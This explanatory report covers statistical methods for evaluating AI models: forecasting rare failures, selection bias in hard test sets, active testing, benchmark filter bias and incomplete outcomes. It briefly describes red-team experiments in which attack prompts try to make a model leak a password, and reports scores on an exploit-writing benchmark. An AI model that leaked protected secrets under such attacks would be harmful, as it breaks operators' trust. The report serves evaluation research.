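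The language model experiment used a game in which the model must not reveal a password. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for either training the model directly to lower its risk or correcting the forecast afterwards.

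In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid that occasionally contained many traps. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for higher reward reduced it by a factor of 15. The method had a clear advantage only after a further correction to both forecasts, with a factor of 52 compared with 26 for ordinary training.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. In the password game, the score measured only whether the first word fragment of the reply gave the password away, so a model could have learned to leak it later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none.

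The method still needs some large tests, because training requires many tasks with known risk scores. It makes most sense for developers who will need repeated forecasts from small tests. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for the largest models.

### When deployment differs from the test

All these estimates assume that the test cases resemble those the model will handle in use, or that the evaluator knows how they differ. Suppose a model passes 3,000 runs without a failure, but only 30 of them are in Welsh. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.1%, while the bound for Welsh alone is 9.5%. If the share of Welsh requests later rises from 1% to 20%, the overall failure rate could be nearly 2% and still be consistent with the test results. An evaluator who knows the new share can reweight the results, but the estimate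 for Welsh still rests on only 30 runs.

Small changes in inputs can greatly affect the risk of rare, severe failures. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A test that uses only one wording per request may therefore miss the most dangerous wording. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. For example, adding one dangerous request per million barely changes the overall mix, but a billion uses would include about 1,000 dangerous requests.

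In the password game, they deliberately drew the test prompts from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. This mismatch raised the original model's squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8. Training with the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of 59, almost as much as training without one. But this training required examples of the deployment prompts, so it doesn't protect against a kind of attack that the developers have never seen.

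Jones and colleagues did not study such mismatches, but they suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release. Developers can check whether past usage is a good guide by making a forecast from older logs and comparing it with the highest risk scores in newer ones. This is a harder test than a random split because it includes real changes in what users ask. It may still miss attackers who adapt to the new model, so Jones and colleagues also propose tracking the highest risk score after release and updating the forecast as new queries arrive.

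## What a score on a deliberately hard test set means

Engineers often turn the failures they find into a permanent test to check whether later models still fail. A score on such a test depends on how they chose the cases as well as how good the model is.

### Why selected failures look worse than they are

Suppose a pool contains 50 hard cases, each of which model A fails 80% of the time, and 950 easy cases, each of which it fails 5% of the time. Its failure rate on the pool is 8.75%. An evaluator runs every case once and keeps the ones that A fails. On average, the evaluator keeps 40 hard cases and 47.5 easy ones, or about 88 in total.

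A has failed all 88, but on a fresh trial it will fail only about 39% of them. More than half are cases that A nearly always passes, each included because of one unlucky trial. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of results picked for being extreme to be less extreme the next time.

This effect can make a useless change look like a fix. If engineers change something irrelevant and rerun the 88 failed cases, only about 34 will fail again, and the engineers may conclude that they have fixed 61% of the problem. Rerunning the old model on the same cases would show the same drop.

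The remedy is to select cases with one set of runs and score the model with another. Using more runs for the selection also removes more of the easy cases, but it loses some hard ones.

| Selection rule | Cases kept | Hard cases among them | Failure rate on a fresh trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one trial | 88 | 40 | 39% |
| Fails two out of two | 34 | 32 | 75% |
| Fails three out of three | 26 | 26 | 80% |

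Fresh runs don't help when a model always gives the same result on a case, as in the games used by Betten and colleagues. In those games, the drop appears only when a different policy plays, so it takes one policy to select the cases and another to score them.

### Recovering the pool average

The 39% is correct for those 88 cases but doesn't estimate the failure rate on the pool. An evaluator can estimate the pool's rate if every case had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Suppose the evaluator keeps all 88 failures and a random tenth of the roughly 912 passes, about 179 cases in total. A will fail 22% of them on a fresh trial. Giving each sampled pass a weight of ten, and each failure a weight of one, gives an estimate of 8.75% for the pool. With only the 88 failures, no weighting could give the pool's rate, because the cases that passed had no chance of selection.

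Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, applied this idea to pools without labels, where the main expense is finding out the right answers. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts the loss on each case, and the evaluator picks cases at random with probabilities proportional to the predictions. A plain average of the results would overstate the loss, so each result gets the weight

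v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the number of cases the evaluator can label, m is the case's position in the selection order, and q is the chance of picking it at that step. With a pool of 1,000 and 100 labels, the first case picked gets a weight of 0.28 if its chance of selection was five times the average, and 4.6 if it was a fifth of the average. The weights make the estimate correct on average, no matter how poorly the surrogate predicts.

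Poor predictions make the estimate less precise. If the selection probabilities were exactly proportional to the true losses, a single label would give the exact average. But if the surrogate predicts almost no loss on a case that the model gets badly wrong, that case will rarely be selected, and its large weight can distort the estimate when it is, as in importance sampling. Kossen and colleagues limit this risk by giving every case a minimum chance of selection.

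With good surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two image datasets and about half as many on a harder one. When an image classifier trained on only 250 examples served as its own surrogate, the estimates were worse than those from random sampling. A random forest, a much simpler model, was the best surrogate for that classifier, probably because it made different mistakes.

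In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. Their surrogate learns from a few labelled examples in its prompt and needs no further training. It can be a tenth of the size of the tested model, which only has to run on the selected cases. On text classification tasks, the squared error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling, about the same reduction as labelling 47% more randomly chosen cases. They also estimate the error from a single run by resampling the weighted results. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, so they were slightly too narrow.

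Berrada and colleagues traced active testing's poor performance in one of their settings to wrong labels in a set of film reviews. This probably happened because a good surrogate predicts that the tested model will be right about a mislabelled review, which gives that review a low chance of selection. If it is selected, a large weight multiplies the false error.

Weighting individual cases may not work for models that write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried two versions on four benchmarks, and neither beat random sampling. They attribute this to the surrogate often being confident on cases where the tested model was not, which gave those cases heavy weights that dominated the estimate. Their alternative has the surrogate answer each question ten times, then groups the questions by how much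 the answers differ in meaning. It samples somewhat more heavily from the groups with more disagreement and weights each group by its size. With 70 labels, this reduced the squared error by up to 28%.

That design is cautious because its formula for dividing the labels includes a constant that keeps any group's sampling rate to no more than about 1.7 times another's, apart from rounding. The resulting test estimates the average well but will contain only modestly more failures than a random sample.

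Some methods select questions without assigning the selection probabilities an evaluator would need to correct the scores. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Select-LLM, which always picks the question on which the leading candidate models' answers differ most. Select-LLM found the best model with up to 82% fewer labels than the next best method. But the scores on its questions are useful only for choosing between the candidates, because questions on which they agree had little or no chance of being selected.

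### Unfairness to the model used as a filter

Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but a test built from one model's failures is still harder for that model than for others. Suppose models A and B each fail 8.75% of the pool and each have 50 hard cases, with none in common. On the 88 cases that A failed, A will fail 39% of fresh trials and B will fail 7%. If they share half of their hard cases, B will fail 23%.

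In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how the choice of filter model affects the ranking of 18 language models on four datasets. They used each model in turn as the filter, training simple classifiers on its internal representations and removing the examples those classifiers usually got right. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining examples. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter came from the same pretrained model, and none rose.

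The rankings also depended on which model was the filter, even among models that weren't used to make it. On MNLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. When scores are this close together, a few answers can change the rankings.

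Tests that people write to fool a particular model have a similar bias, though the evidence is weaker. For two rounds of the ANLI dataset, annotators wrote examples that a version of RoBERTa-large got wrong. Most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested on those rounds scored near chance, but RoBERTa-large scored well below it.

Newer benchmarks often use several reference models as filters. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) proves that serving as a filter can't raise a model's score if the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. Suppose a benchmark drops every question that more than half of eight models answer correctly. A model's own answer affects whether a question is dropped only when exactly four of the other seven models are right. In that case, the question is dropped only if the model also answers correctly, so its answer can remove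 only questions it got right.

The penalty shrinks as more reference models vote. In simulations with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a model lost 4.07 points with eight reference models and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, it lost 6.48 points with eight and 1.03 with 64. When Li filtered with the answers to one version of the programming prompts and scored with the answers to another, about a third of the penalty remained. That third can't come from using the same answers for both filtering and scoring, so the filter had found weaknesses that the models showed in both versions.

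Models related to the reference models also score lower. When four of the eight reference models came from one family, such as Llama or Qwen, other models in that family scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models, than when only one reference model came from that family.

Li also looked for these effects in MMLU-Pro, where four of the eight filter models came from the Llama 2 family. Five of the eight had results on the original MMLU questions. On the questions that MMLU-Pro kept, these five did 1.68 points worse than models of similar overall accuracy. Llama-2-13b did 5.36 points worse, while Yi-6B did about a point better.

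The filter mainly affected the rankings of weak models and the Llama 2 family. The table shows how many pairs of models switched order when scored on only the kept questions instead of all the questions, and compares this with random subsets of the same size.

| Models compared | Pairs | Pairs reversed | Reversed in random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter models and unrelated models | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
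| Only those scoring at least 30% on the kept questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |

Guessing scores 25% on these questions, so most of the reversals were between models that could hardly answer them. When Li added models descended from the filters, 36 reversals were too large to be explained by chance, and in all 36 the model that fell behind was descended from Llama 2. The human review after the filtering may have contributed, since the published data don't show which step removed each question. Filtering doesn't always have this effect. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps 148 of 1,140 tasks, partly by dropping those that most of its reference models solved, and it reversed no more pairs of models than random subsets did.

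Li recommends that benchmark builders name the reference models, publish those models' results on each question, and report their scores separately from other models' scores. Another solution is to select questions using the models of half the developers and rank only the models of the other half. No model is then ranked on questions selected using its own answers, but the answers of a related model from another developer may still have been used.

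### Why such tests are still useful

Phang and colleagues found that filtering made the datasets harder for nearly all the models, and that the stronger models still tended to rank higher on two of the four datasets. They don't conclude that evaluators should give up adversarial tests, but they advise against judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to filter it.

A biased ranking matters much less when the goal is to find faults. If a model keeps giving a wrong answer in fresh runs, engineers have something to fix, whichever model was used to find the case. Betten and colleagues want developers to run a shared set of hard cases early, so they can correct common weaknesses before running a search tailored to the final policy.

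Hard test sets tend to accumulate faulty examples, so someone has to check that the failures are real. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters kept more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. They suggest collecting more human judgements for these examples and testing whether a model can predict how the judgements divide. Faulty tasks affect scores on other benchmarks too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing tasks flagged by an audit raised the average score on all five benchmarks examined.

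### How hard tests age

Hard cases become easy as models improve. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that recent models were close to perfect on its standard set of requests for disallowed content, so the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. OpenAI planned to stop publishing that set and replace it with a harder one called Production Benchmarks, which it was still using for GPT-5.6 in 2026. A single new model can also reach the maximum score on a test that its predecessor found difficult. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, OpenAI reported 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

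Part of the apparent progress on an old test can come from how its cases were selected. If A is last year's model and B is this year's, the failure rate on the test built from A's failures drops from 39% to 7% even though B is no better. To measure progress, a developer needs cases chosen without using either model, or a second test built from B's failures. In this example, A would fail 7% of the second test and B would fail 39%.

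Developers may also train towards a test once they know what is in it. Suppose the pool of 1,000 is a sample from millions of possible requests, and developers train A on the 88 failures until it passes them all. Its failure rate on new requests might fall or stay at 8.75%. Developers can find out by training on half of the failures and keeping the other half for scoring. If the model improves much more on the half it was trained on, the training mainly fixed those particular failures.

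Models may have seen test material without anyone intending it. Because GPT-6 Astra might have benefited from exposure to old software vulnerabilities, OpenAI also tested it on two new benchmarks. New cases solve this problem, but scores on them can't be compared with earlier scores unless the developer also runs the older models on the new cases.

### What system cards say about real-world rates

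OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on the Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations based on real use and built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. On the harassment cases, 82.2% of GPT-5.5's responses were acceptable. According to the card, error rates on these benchmarks are "not representative of average production traffic".

To estimate how GPT-5.5 would behave in ordinary use, OpenAI took a broadly representative set of recent conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply for each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of replies would potentially violate the harassment policy. The rate on the hard set is more than 300 times as high, but both figures can be right because the hard set's conversations were chosen for their difficulty.

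The lower figure is also uncertain. OpenAI calls the method experimental and reports that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased, partly because traffic changes over time. OpenAI expects the true rate to be even lower, because the estimate leaves out the other safeguards around the model.

Small changes on the hard set also need checking. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% in the hate category, down from 94.3% for its predecessor, but OpenAI found that the lower score was due to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Scores can also change after publication. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health results because of a faulty configuration and updated some of its alignment tests, so anyone comparing two system cards should check which versions they used.

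OpenAI also tests factual accuracy on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response. If the predecessor wrote some of the flagged answers, part of the gain may come from testing on conversations chosen because it had failed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and from people trying to break the model. That supports a comparison between the two on difficult requests, but it doesn't show how often either model fails in ordinary use.

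### Tail claims when some outcomes are missing

Users don't flag every error, and in many applications nobody learns how some cases turned out. A hospital may not know what happened to patients who went elsewhere for later treatment. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that these gaps can make the worst cases impossible to assess, even with unlimited data of the same kind.

In one of Mansouri's examples, the outcome is yes or no, and evaluators know it for only 25% of cases. Half of those known outcomes are yes. One model always predicts no and the other always predicts yes, so their observed error rates are identical. If every hidden outcome is no, the CVaR at η = 50% is 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second. If every hidden outcome is yes, the values swap. The observed records are the same in both cases, so evaluators can't tell from them which model is safer.

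An evaluator can make progress by assuming a limit on how much the hidden cases differ from the observed ones. Mansouri's limit, Γ, applies to the odds of an outcome, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If Γ = 2, the odds of failure among hidden cases are between half and twice the odds among observed cases with the same recorded characteristics.

Suppose the evaluator knows the results of 80% of a set of similar requests, and 4% of those failed. With η = 10%, the CVaR of these pass/fail results is ten times the failure rate, up to 100%, and the possible values are:

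| Limit on the odds (Γ) | Overall failure rate | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hidden cases fail equally often) | 4.0% | 40% |
| 2 | 3.6–4.7% | 36–47% |
| 5 | 3.4–6.6% | 34–66% |
| No limit | 3.2–23.2% | 32–100% |

Collecting more requests in the same way would not narrow these ranges. Evaluators also cannot determine the right Γ from the observed results, so they have to choose it using knowledge of why outcomes are missing. If the highest acceptable CVaR is 50%, the model passes with Γ = 2 but not with Γ = 5. Evaluators working from a finite sample must widen the range further to allow for sampling error.

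The other way to narrow the range is to find out some of the missing outcomes. For a fixed loss threshold, Mansouri ranks hidden cases by the width of the range of possible probabilities, multiplied by how much the outcome would change the loss above the threshold and divided by the cost of finding out. A case with a very uncertain outcome has no priority if neither outcome would push its loss above the threshold.

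Mansouri tested this on loans with known repayments by hiding some of the outcomes. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about losses above the threshold, compared with 16% when they were recovered at random. The recovered cases were again chosen deliberately, so their failure rate doesn't describe the cases that remain hidden. Mansouri therefore keeps the original limits on the odds for those cases.
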